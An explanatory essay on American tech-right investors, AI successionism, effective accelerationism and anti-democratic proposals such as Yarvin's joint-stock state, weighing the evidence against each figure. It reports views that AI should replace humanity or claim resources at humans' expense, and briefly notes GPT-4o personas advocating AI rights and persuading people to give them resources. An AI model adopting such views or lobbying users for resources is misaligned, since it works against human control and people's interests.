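# Technology investors, political power and authoritarian politics in the age of AI

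## Who are these investors, and what are they accused of?

The tech right is a loose name for a group of American technology investors and founders who moved to the Republican Party or to Donald Trump, mostly between 2020 and 2024. Many of them own large stakes in artificial intelligence companies. Their industry had leaned Democratic for three decades. A 2017 survey of 600 leading people in technology found that only 8% had voted for Trump the year before, according to a review essay in Compact. By late 2026 members of the group had paid for campaigns, worked in the White House and sold software, weapons and rocket launches to the government. Some have also said that people like them should be free to leave democratic government behind, or have praised thinkers who would let machines replace humanity. Critics cite these facts together to accuse a movement of very rich men of using AI to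 escape control by voters. Most of the separate facts are on the public record, but whether they are connected is disputed.

### Venture money and founder control

A venture capitalist buys stakes in young private companies with money pooled from others, usually pension funds, university endowments and rich families, and expects a few large successes to pay for many failures. The partners who pick the companies commonly take a fifth of the fund's profit, plus a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund.

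A hypothetical $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Fifteen fail, four return what they cost, and one grows fiftyfold. The fund gets back $270 million, and the partners take a fifth of the $170 million profit, or $34 million. If a new law halved the value of the one winner, the profit would drop to $45 million and the partners' share to $9 million, a loss of nearly three quarters. If the winner is an AI company, a few million dollars spent on shaping AI law is small compared with that loss.

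Some funds now depend even more on a few companies. Peter Thiel and two partners started Founders Fund in San Francisco in 2005 with $50 million, of which Thiel supplied $38 million. By 2025 the firm managed roughly $17 billion with 38 employees. Its first fund for mature start-ups invested an average of $55 million in each of 31 companies, while its third, raised in 2025, was to invest about $460 million in each of ten. That year the firm also made its largest investment, $1 billion in the weapons maker Anduril. The government is both the main customer and the regulator of a company like that, so a change of policy can reduce its value in two ways. The journalist Jacob Silverman, whose book *Gilded Rage* the essay in Compact discusses, also points to interest rates. Near-zero rates had flooded venture firms with cash in the 2010s, and when rates rose after the pandemic, he argues, the industry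 "would have to bend government policy" to keep growing.

Founders can hold power in a different way, through voting stock. A company can issue two classes of shares, one with more votes per share, and give that class to the founder. If those shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one, a founder who holds all of them can outvote everyone else while owning just over 9% of the company.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, is the largest current case. When it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, giving him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that the sale would reduce this to about 82.4%, still enough to elect or remove most of the board. Shareholders who dislike how he runs the company can sell their shares but cannot outvote him. Only holders of the ten-vote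 shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he could lose his job only by voting against himself, as a group of fund overseers pointed out in a letter described by Fortune (2026). His control extends to xAI, his AI laboratory, which had merged with the social network X before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX also rents computing power to the rival laboratory Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

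### The people

Nine men come up most often. Some of them are venture capitalists; Musk, Alex Karp and Palmer Luckey mainly run companies.

| Person | Firm | Main AI holdings | Public political role to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Founders Fund; co-founder of Palantir | Palantir (data analysis for governments and companies); SpaceX and Anduril through the fund | No office. Financed the rise of Vice President J.D. Vance; gives to Republicans in Congress |
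| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | xAI and X, both inside SpaceX; Tesla's robots | Top Republican donor of 2024; led the cost-cutting office DOGE in 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI and Anduril through the fund | Announced support for Trump in 2024; their firm funds a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | AI start-ups through the fund | Became White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 |
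| Balaji Srinivasan | Invests on his own account; former partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Guillaume Verdon's computer-chip company | No office. Promotes the "network state", an online community that acquires land and seeks recognition as a country |
| Garry Tan | Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups | Y Combinator's AI start-ups; Verdon's company | Donor and campaigner in San Francisco politics |
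| Alex Karp | Palantir | Palantir shares | No office. Argues for a close union of the technology industry and the state |
| Palmer Luckey | Anduril | Anduril shares | Republican fundraiser; sells drones and missiles to the Pentagon |

Business ties link the people in the table. Thiel, Musk and Sacks worked together at the payments company PayPal. Founders Fund was the first institutional investor in both SpaceX and Palantir, and Thiel recruited Karp, a friend from law school, to run Palantir. Such networks are common in venture capital, where investors back people they already know, and they are weak evidence of shared politics. Karp long described himself as a man of the left, and the reviewer in Compact thinks he is best understood as a Cold War liberal born too late.

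### The accusation and its four links

The journalist Sigal Samuel made a strong version of the accusation in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Samuel had attended a private symposium in New York in September 2025 for successionists, who believe that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the main bearer of intelligence and value. Samuel wrote that supporters of this view are "building real political power, with links to the authoritarian right". According to Samuel, several rich technologists who have embraced successionism also want to escape democratic governments so badly that they seek their own sovereign colonies, Musk in space and Thiel and Andreessen in privately run cities on Earth.

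That charge combines four separate claims. The first is that these investors really think AI should succeed humanity. The second is that they want to live and do business where voters cannot overrule them. The third is that they get what they want from governments, and the fourth is that other people end up less free or less safe as a result.

Each link can fail separately, as Samuel's own examples show. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes some thinkers of effective accelerationism, an online movement begun in 2022 that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Tan put the movement's abbreviation, e/acc, in a social media profile, and both he and Srinivasan invested in the chip company of Verdon, the movement's founder. These actions suggest sympathy with the movement, but they fall well short of showing that the three men want humanity replaced. The case that Musk holds this belief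 is weaker still. Samuel places him nearer to transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, and recalls that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for objecting to a future run by digital minds. Samuel describes Thiel as a supporter of new cities but offers no evidence that he is a successionist.

Investors can do harm without holding any particular philosophy. A company that controls something a government cannot do without has power over that government, whatever its owner thinks about the destiny of the universe. The influence and harm links could therefore hold even if the belief link failed, and a critic who proves that someone holds a strange belief has not yet shown that the belief affects anything in Washington.

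### What to call it

Writers on this subject often use authoritarianism, oligarchy and technocracy interchangeably, though they mean different things. Under authoritarian rule, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and courts, newspapers and opposition parties work only as far as the rulers let them. Oligarchy is rule by a few rich people, with or without elections. A country can count its votes honestly and still be an oligarchy if a handful of donors decide who can afford to run. In a technocracy, experts make the decisions. *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026) discusses its extreme form, a society managed like a factory floor, where optimisation crowds out consultation and compromise.

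Fascism is the narrowest of the four terms. In *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* (Fuchs, 2026), the media scholar Christian Fuchs defines it as a "terroristic, anti-democratic mode of organisation" marked by leadership cults, nationalism and the division of people into friends and enemies. "Techno-authoritarianism" is a newer, disputed term for politics that uses control of technology to let rulers or owners escape the limits set by elections, courts or a free press.

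Gil Durán, a journalist and former adviser to Democratic politicians, uses the strongest word, fascism, in the subtitle of his 2026 bestseller, *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*. Durán told Hendrix (2026), in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, that the book is about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who believe they are destined to end democracy and who use cryptocurrency and AI as weapons. He traces their ideas from a 1997 book of predictions, *The Sovereign Individual*, through Thiel to Srinivasan and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a corporate dictatorship. Tanguay summarises this lineage with approval in a piece also titled *The Nerd Reich*.

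The case for the label "tech fascist" is thin. Durán starts from the Italian *fascio*, a bundle, and argues that Mussolini bundled institutions under the state while tech fascists bundle technologies toward authoritarian goals. The reviewer in Compact replies that plenty of regimes bundle things, and finds it implausible that Thiel is the hidden power in an administration whose 2024 campaign he sat out. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, shares Durán's alarm at Thiel's "affinity for authoritarianism" but notes that the book is sold as an account of Silicon Valley and is mostly about Thiel. Barrett also observes that Thiel, who talks of escaping politics, still gives millions to keep Republicans in control of Congress and to defeat a proposed tax on billionaires in California.

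Anton Shekhovtsov, a scholar of the European far right, thinks the word "fascist" is misleading here. In *Worse than Fascism*, Shekhovtsov (2026) writes that fascists exalt a nation or race, need permanent enemies whom they hate for what they are, and want a strong state. The people he calls techno-oligarchs, he argues, reject duties to any collective, and their enemy is oversight and whoever is exercising it at the moment. They strip the state of its protective functions but keep its power to coerce. Shekhovtsov considers this the greater danger, though he grants that techno-oligarchs have committed no crimes on the fascist scale. His claim is a forecast of where their logic leads, so it is hard to check against anything Musk or Thiel has done so far.

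The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff avoid both labels and use "Muskism" instead, modelled on Fordism, the system of mass production and rising wages named after Henry Ford. In the conversation with Bateman and colleagues, Tarnoff defines it as "the promise of sovereignty through technology". Governments and households use Musk's satellites, rockets, cars and software to become more self-reliant, and end up dependent on him. The political scientist Henry Farrell saw the SpaceX share prospectus as a prime example. In *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, Farrell (2026) wrote on the day of the listing that the prospectus's moon base and cities on other planets are a promissory note that Musk can turn into money and political standing.

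Shekhovtsov sees a hollowed-out state, but Slobodian and Tarnoff see one that gains capacity. In Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), they argue that SpaceX wants its client governments to be strong, provided that they depend on SpaceX for that strength. They also see Musk as much closer to classic fascism than the rootless individualist Shekhovtsov describes. Publishers Weekly's *Muskism* quotes their account of the "purified community" that Musk promises, which is open only to people who belong to a white European West by culture and descent, and is maintained in part by mass deportation. Yet Slobodian told Gultasli, in *Prof. Slobodian*, that Musk backs far-right parties in Europe mainly because he expects them to win and to be useful to his business. Whether Musk looks like a nationalist or an opportunist therefore depends on which of his acts the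 observer considers.

Slobodian also warned Gultasli against treating technology chiefs as new kings. When Musk tried to govern through DOGE, he missed his savings targets and his popularity collapsed.

Some writers who still use the word "fascism" do not mean a single organised movement. Astra Taylor, co-author of *End Times Fascism*, calls the far right "a fractious movement" (Taylor and desikan, 2026, *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power*). Of all these terms, fascism is the hardest to justify, because it requires evidence about nation, leader and violence. Critics have assembled some of this evidence for Musk, but hardly any for someone like Tan. Oligarchy is much easier to show, because it requires only that a few rich people have a decisive say in government.

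### How strong is the evidence about a person?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all kinds of evidence as equal. Offices held, contracts won and laws changed help show influence but reveal little about belief. Evidence of what someone believes or wants falls into four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest.

- The person said it, in a signed essay, a recorded interview or a post. Andreessen's list of patron saints belongs here, though praising a thinker is weaker than stating the thinker's view as one's own.
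- The person funded it. Money shows commitment, but to what? Tan's investment in Verdon's company paid for work on efficient computers, and an investor may want only the computers.
- The person worked or appeared with those who say it. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the successionist symposium, and so did the former congressman Brad Carson, who went there to tell the room that AI should remain a tool.
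- Critics infer it. Slobodian's remark to Gultasli that for Musk democracy is almost "yesterday's problem" is a reading of Musk's conduct by a historian who has studied him closely. Musk did not say it.

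## Which investors want AI to succeed humanity?

The people who openly say that AI should replace humanity are mostly researchers and writers, plus one start-up founder, Guillaume Verdon. The investors accused of sharing this view have said much less about it. Some have praised its supporters or invested in Verdon's company. Musk says he was arguing against it in 2015.

### The argument

The case for succession has three premises and a conclusion.

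1. Minds are what matter morally, because only minds can have good or bad experiences. The species a mind belongs to and the material it runs on make no difference.
2. AI minds could one day hold far more of this value than human minds can.
3. When two possible futures compete, people should choose the one with more value in it.
4. So people who resist replacement by such minds are only favouring their own kind, as racists do.

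Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, spoke at a New York symposium for successionists in September 2025. According to Vox, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch now carrying it, and asked whether people should keep hold of the flame if AI could spread it much further.

*Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, describes and rejects the argument that AI minds could hold more value simply because there would be more of them. The argument is that a human life is fragile and takes many resources to sustain, and the same resources could support many more contented digital minds. If the resources that keep one person alive at a wellbeing of 10 could run 1,000 digital minds at a wellbeing of 1 each, the digital minds would have a total wellbeing of 1,000, so anyone who maximises the total would have to replace the person.

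Each AI mind might also count for more morally than a human one. Some philosophers think that creatures with richer mental lives have a higher moral status, which would explain why many people care more about a chimpanzee than a shrimp. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) points out that if artificial minds had a higher moral status than people, they might have a legitimate claim on scarce resources even at humanity's expense.

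The case for letting AI succeed humanity depends heavily on the rule that people should always choose the future with the most value. Someone can agree that minds matter whatever they are made of, and that AI may become conscious, and still deny that living people must make way for it. Hardly anyone thinks a couple should give up their house because a larger and happier family would enjoy it more.

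Successionists also disagree about what should happen to humans. Faggella's stated aim is an AI so wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as an example of successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but adds that their position still allows digital species to replace humanity. A researcher from a major AI company went further at the New York event, telling Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit.

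### From Moravec to the "Worthy Successor" meetings

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea much of its vocabulary. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he imagined a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted that robots would surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

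He expected people to stay in charge for some time first. He forecast that around 2050 automated companies would do nearly all the work, human voters would tax them to give everyone a pension, and robots would have no vote, however clever they were. A year later he sounded more fatalistic. In an interview that Elon University keeps in its collection of predictions, he told Wired that progress "is inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is.

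At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled this in his book *Life 3.0*, according to Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Musk disagreed, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone biased towards his own species.

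In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). He told the jury that the insult was the reason OpenAI existed, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Musk had a motive to tell the story this way, since he was presenting himself as the founder of a charity meant to protect people from companies like Google. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Tegmark's recollection supports the gist of the quarrel, but Musk is the only source for the remark about extinction.

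Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", gave the idea a new basis with effective accelerationism, or e/acc. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from thermodynamics. Matter that receives energy from outside can rearrange itself to absorb and release more of it, a process the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation. Verdon infers that futures are more likely if matter in them captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. In his account, life spreads because more living things use up energy faster, and intelligence helps them find it. He shares with the philosopher Nick Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence that does the same on a larger scale.

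Verdon then advises people to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of intelligence. He argues that they should leave new technology to the market, because heavy regulation reduces the variety that evolution works on. He also argues that intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach most usable energy, which lies beyond Earth. He calls himself a post-humanist and writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

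In June 2025 Faggella brought together about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge for an afternoon called "Worthy Successor", according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that remains a tool forever. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he wrote on LinkedIn that founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion had come, and said that the big laboratories avoid the subject because their incentives do not permit it. The description of the guests is his own, and some may have come out of curiosity. He also runs a podcast series on worthy successors, and interviewed the moral philosopher Peter Singer in the episode *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*.

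### Does the argument work?

Verdon's version doesn't show that people ought to do what the universe tends to do, as a reader pointed out in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Suppose a doctor could treat your mother's cancer but declined because it is the will of the universe that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to younger living things. Even if the biology is correct, it gives the doctor no reason to let her die.

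The physics is also weaker support than it looks. Verdon relies on a result called a fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance that a process runs forwards with the chance that it runs in reverse. In simplified form,

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is a constant of nature. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to undo itself. That holds for a forest fire as much as for a brain, and nothing in the equation makes one better than the other. Nor does it give any reason to hurry.

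Verdon could say that he is only backing the likely winner, since he expects natural selection to favour higher intelligence, but he would still need to give people a reason to support that outcome. If it is a law of nature, it needs no help from a movement, and if it does need help, people have a choice. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit advises immediate scepticism towards anyone who claims to understand the arc of history, arguing that every genocidal ideology has made the same claim.

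These objections don't affect Faggella's case, which does not need thermodynamics. Doubt about whether machines would be conscious is a bigger problem for him, because successionists start from the premise that only experience matters. On that premise, a future run by machines that feel nothing has no value, however clever the machines are. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts two futures. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and have their own art, philosophy and political squabbles. In the other, a single unconscious system kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander also asks whether AIs would be separate individuals or more like a hive mind, and whether they would still make music, which in humans may be a by-product of how the brain works.

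Verdon replies that "zombie" intelligence is not a concern, because unconscious minds would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. He assumes that consciousness is a competitive advantage but gives no evidence for it. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, and few people think the programs feel anything. Asking AI systems whether they are conscious would not settle the matter, because persuasiveness is not evidence of consciousness. Kulveit notes that some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, advocate for AI rights and have already persuaded people to give them resources.

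Samuel argues in Vox that no one can rank species from outside, because value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". A successionist can reply that a conscious AI would be valuable to itself in the same way. If every group may put itself first, humans would have no grounds to object when a stronger group did so.

Alexander's answer avoids that problem because it relies on rights that any conscious being could claim. He imagines scientists detecting a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and thinks it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, aliens who ignore the rights to life, liberty and property are not as superior as they think. By the same reasoning, he would be most willing to accept AI successors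 if they did not take over by force.

*Eigenism* gives wellbeing moral weight only when it is connected to the lives of others, so a billion contented programs running in isolation would not outweigh a human community. In this account, new minds gain moral weight as the community takes them in, and AIs would not be given significant autonomy until then. A serious drawback is that a hermit, or a tribe that nobody has met, would also seem to count for less.

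Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, compares AI with children. Landymore reports that he asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents would want a button to turn a child off if it did the wrong thing. Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought their replacement "would be OK". The comparison leaves out consent. Kulveit replies that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to happen through force or trickery.

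Kulveit also accuses successionists of switching between a claim that is easy to defend and one that is much harder. The easy claim is that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, perhaps after humans have become much wiser and have thought about it for a long time. The harder one is that whatever succession happens by default will be good. Faggella requires the successor to be worthy, unlike Verdon, who trusts competition to produce good results. But someone still has to judge whether an AI is worthy, and about 100 guests in a mansion have no authority to do that for everyone else.

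### What the investors have said and done

Verdon and Faggella have stated the view explicitly, but Verdon receives money from investors rather than investing it, and Faggella is known for his research and events. The evidence that investors themselves hold the view is less direct.

**Andreessen** listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. But he also wrote there that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is hard to reconcile with wanting AI to succeed humanity. Kulveit quotes the passage, which goes on to call people conquerors, as an echo of the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who also co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. The echo may count against Andreessen in other ways, but the passage keeps humans in charge. He could admire the e/acc writers for their love of speed and dislike of regulation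 without wanting anyone replaced.

**Tan and Srinivasan** invested in Verdon's company, Extropic, which designs computers for AI. Extropic (2023) announced a first funding round of $14.1 million and named fifteen individual backers, including the two men, the head of Shopify and a co-founder of Dropbox. Backers this varied probably did not share a theory of cosmic evolution. Tan's use of "e/acc" in his profile is slightly stronger evidence of his views, since he chose to display it, but someone who only wanted faster AI would be just as likely to write it. Verdon ends his founding notes with enthusiasm for Srinivasan's network states, but this doesn't show what Srinivasan thinks of Verdon's ideas.

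The most famous evidence is **Thiel's** hesitation in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat brought up AI enthusiasts who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it. Asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", according to Complex. The pause may have reflected doubt about the answer, or about what counts as human once people start altering their bodies, but his explicit answer is better evidence than either guess. Earlier in the interview, he had given a more ordinary reason for backing AI, saying that without it the world would be in almost total stagnation.

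**Musk** has repeatedly spoken against successionism. He attacked the view in his testimony about Page. In the same testimony, Roytburg reported, he described the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as "AI-human symbiosis" for the sake of safety. That is a transhumanist hope, in which people change but carry on. He has also called humans a "bootloader" for digital minds, after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The word describes what he thinks may happen but does not by itself show that he welcomes it. His actions are harder to reconcile with his fears. According to Dawn, the judge in the OpenAI case found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field whose risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

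Samuel also counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the sympathisers because he once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads like a boast about speed. Horowitz, Sacks, Karp and Luckey are not among the technology leaders whom Samuel describes as having come on board. So of the nine men most often accused of belonging to one movement, the evidence connects three with e/acc, through praise or money, and does not show that any of them wants AI to replace humanity.

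### How common is the view?

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers or investors whether AI should replace humanity. The closest is a survey of AI's risks and benefits, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, 99,516 people who had published AI papers were invited to take part, and 4,260 responses were analysed. Only 3% of those who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named a threat to human existence. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%.

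The 3% is not evidence for successionism. Researchers may leave out extinction because they think it unlikely or consider fraud and fake news more urgent, not because they would welcome it. The survey is also a poor guide to investors' views. It was not aimed at investors, about 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and fewer than one in twelve of those invited replied.

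The remaining evidence is the impressions of people who spend time in the industry. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews laboratory researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some "influential and prominent people" were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or preferred that they not. One had said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. Sun did not think this view was common inside the laboratories. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Samuel insists that it is "not a fringe view". Yet Faggella himself told Brad Carson, the former congressman who defended AI as a tool, that Carson was in probably the only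 room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

### Why it appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit asks why successionism would spread, whether or not it is true. He starts with the discomfort of people who work on advanced AI. Most of them know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, yet they are building such minds anyway and want to think of themselves as good. He also points to sadness that human skill and achievement may stop mattering, dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and long experience of new technology making life better.

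An idea that removes this tension has an advantage over one that doesn't. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it are heroes and losing human control is progress. This view can draw on existing ideas, including contempt for humans as cruel apes, the extension of anti-racism to machines, Moravec's description of AIs as humanity's children, and the claim that the whole process is inevitable. Kulveit expects the view to become more attractive as very capable AI gets closer, and to appeal most to people socially closest to its development. He adds that chatbots now spread softer versions of it when they talk about partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution.

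Successionism is one way to relieve the discomfort, and Kulveit thinks it is one of the less common ones. People building AI can also decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build it first. Investors can use the same excuses, and may feel less discomfort to begin with because they are further from the work.

One commenter objected that Kulveit was psychoanalysing his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit partly agreed, saying that he had similar worries about how ideas of doom spread and that more than one example would have improved the piece. If his account is right, support for succession should be higher among staff of the leading laboratories than among academics who study AI from a distance, which a survey could check.

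## What do they want in place of democratic government?

Thiel, Karp, Srinivasan and the blogger Curtis Yarvin set out four different programmes in their writings, though critics often treat them as sharing a plan for replacing democracy. Thiel wanted to escape politics through technology, Yarvin wants companies to own countries, and Srinivasan wants online communities to buy land and become countries. Karp wants a stronger American state, which is close to the opposite of what the other three propose.

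Apart from Karp, they all rely on exit. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes two ways people can respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave (exit), as a shopper changes shops, or they can complain, protest or vote (voice). Supporters of exit think the threat of losing residents would discipline governments better than elections do.

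### Thiel's escape from politics

Thiel set out his position in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the libertarian web magazine Cato Unbound. Its most quoted sentence is "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." By freedom he meant, among other things, freedom from "confiscatory taxes" and "totalitarian collectives". He had tried student politics at Stanford and thought it had achieved little. He blamed the financial crisis on debt and on a government that insured people against their own recklessness. Governments responded to the crisis with more debt and intervention, and he concluded that voters would not choose free markets however well libertarians argued for them.

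He wrote that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, "two constituencies that are notoriously tough for libertarians", had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. After an outcry he added that it would be absurd to suggest taking women's votes away, and that he did not think any class of people should lose the vote. But he said he had "little hope that voting will make things better", and he did not withdraw his complaint that too many voters want things he opposes.

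Peter Thiel's remedy was technology. PayPal's founders had wanted to create a currency beyond government control, and he hoped the internet would make room for new communities. Outer space offered unlimited room, but he did not expect a libertarian future there before the second half of this century. He thought seasteads, floating towns on the ocean, were much more realistic. He described a "deadly race between politics and technology" that a single person's work might decide.

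Thiel didn't explain who would govern the places people escaped to, though even a floating town needs someone to settle disputes, pay for repairs and decide who may stay. The essay is good evidence that he had given up on democratic politics by 2009, but only weak evidence that he wanted any particular kind of ruler.

Many of these ideas appear in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the American investor James Dale Davidson and the British journalist William Rees-Mogg. Thiel wrote the preface to its 2020 edition. Davidson and Rees-Mogg argued that governments grow large when wealth is easy to seize by force. Industrial states could tax factories and mines heavily because they could not be moved. Once skilled people could earn a living online and keep their savings in encrypted digital money, they predicted, governments would have to compete for them as businesses compete for customers.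 They forecast digital money more than a decade before Bitcoin, which was impressive. Their forecast that states would wither has been less accurate, since rich countries still collect about the same share of national income in tax as in 1997.

AI also complicates the prediction. Thiel has said that if cryptocurrency is libertarian, AI is communist, because it helps a central authority see and manage everything. By that reasoning, Palantir, which analyses data for governments, helps central authorities more than it helps anyone trying to escape them.

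### Yarvin's joint-stock state

Yarvin, a programmer, began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. In *Against political freedom*, published that year on his blog Unqualified Reservations, he named his system neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia, and defined a state as "a business which owns a country". Its owners hold shares they can sell, each of which pays a fraction of the state's profit and carries one vote. The shareholders elect a board that hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and have no vote unless they buy shares.

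Yarvin expects the profit motive to prevent tyranny. If a state broke its promises, it would frighten residents and investors, and its share price would fall. His main example is a state whose only revenue is a property tax. Owners declare a price for each property, pay tax on that price and must sell to anyone who offers it. At a rate of 2%, someone who declared a house at $500,000 would pay $10,000 a year. Declaring $300,000 would save $4,000 a year but let anyone buy the house for that price. Because a contract fixes the rate, the state could earn more only by making property more valuable, which gives it a reason to keep the streets safe and the rules predictable.

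He extended the idea to the whole world in *Patchwork* (2008). In a passage quoted by MR Online, he imagined tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries, each run by its own corporation "without regard to the residents' opinions". People who disliked one could move to another.

Residents would have no political freedom, which Yarvin defines as the freedom to act in order to influence government policy, such as by voting or demonstrating. He says people could still think, say and write whatever they liked, because a secure state would have no reason to care. Yet in the same essay he defends Singapore's suppression of political opposition and agrees with Thomas Hobbes that a government must do whatever is necessary to preserve itself. Residents could therefore speak freely only as long as nobody acted on what they said.

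Yarvin believes that elected politicians do not really govern. He argues that universities and the news media, which he calls "the Cathedral", decide which opinions are respectable without anyone directing them, and that permanent officials turn those opinions into policy. On this view, replacing a president would change little, which is why he proposed to "retire all government employees", as The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* describes.

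Educated professionals do often share assumptions without conspiring. But if professors and journalists hold the real power, it is hard to explain how an elected president overrode their loud objections in 2025, cutting university research grants and pushing out large numbers of federal workers.

His historical argument is weaker still. Yarvin finds it hard to imagine the First World War happening if the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs "still reigned and ruled". All three families were on the throne in 1914, and their governments were among the first to declare war. If he answered that nationalism and mass politics had already weakened them, he would be conceding that monarchy offers little protection against either.

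Thiel supplied seed money for Tlon, the company Yarvin founded in 2013 to develop his Urbit software, according to Bunk's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*. Yarvin had been publishing his political theory for six years by then, so an investor could easily have known about it. But the money was for software, and it does not show that Thiel wanted a joint-stock state. More broadly, The Bulwark concludes that Yarvin gave the tech right permission more than new ideas.

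### Could a board dismiss the ruler?

A company's shareholders can remove its chief executive because courts and police will enforce their decision, but in the state Yarvin proposes, the chief executive commands the police and the army. Yarvin would therefore fit weapons with cryptographic locks, so that they work only with codes that the shareholders ultimately control. If the chief executive rebelled, the board would appoint a replacement and send working codes to loyal units, and the rebels' heavy weapons would stop firing.

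Yarvin defended this scheme in the comments under a post at Econlib (2009). A reader called Devin Finbarr asked who would control the software, and what would happen if officers smuggled in unlocked weapons or started a war to get the existing ones unlocked. He thought everyone in the chain of command would know that the state was very profitable and that the profits were going to somebody else.

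Yarvin replied that a plot would need hundreds or thousands of people to keep quiet, and that the first to report it would earn a large reward. He added that civilian control of the military already works on loyalty alone. But he admitted that democracies benefit from "natural sympathy between voters and citizen-soldiers". His state would lack that sympathy and would have to rely on the locks instead. He also admitted that cryptography could preserve a stable regime but not create one.

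A sympathetic blogger reached a similar conclusion in Anomaly UK's *checked power* (2016). He accepted that shareholder control requires the weapon locks but doubted that they were practical, and fell back on the old idea of the state as a family business. This arrangement removes the board, the only body that could dismiss a bad ruler.

Some versions of the scheme keep the board secret, presumably so that the chief executive cannot arrest its members. Residents then could not know whether their ruler still answered to anyone.

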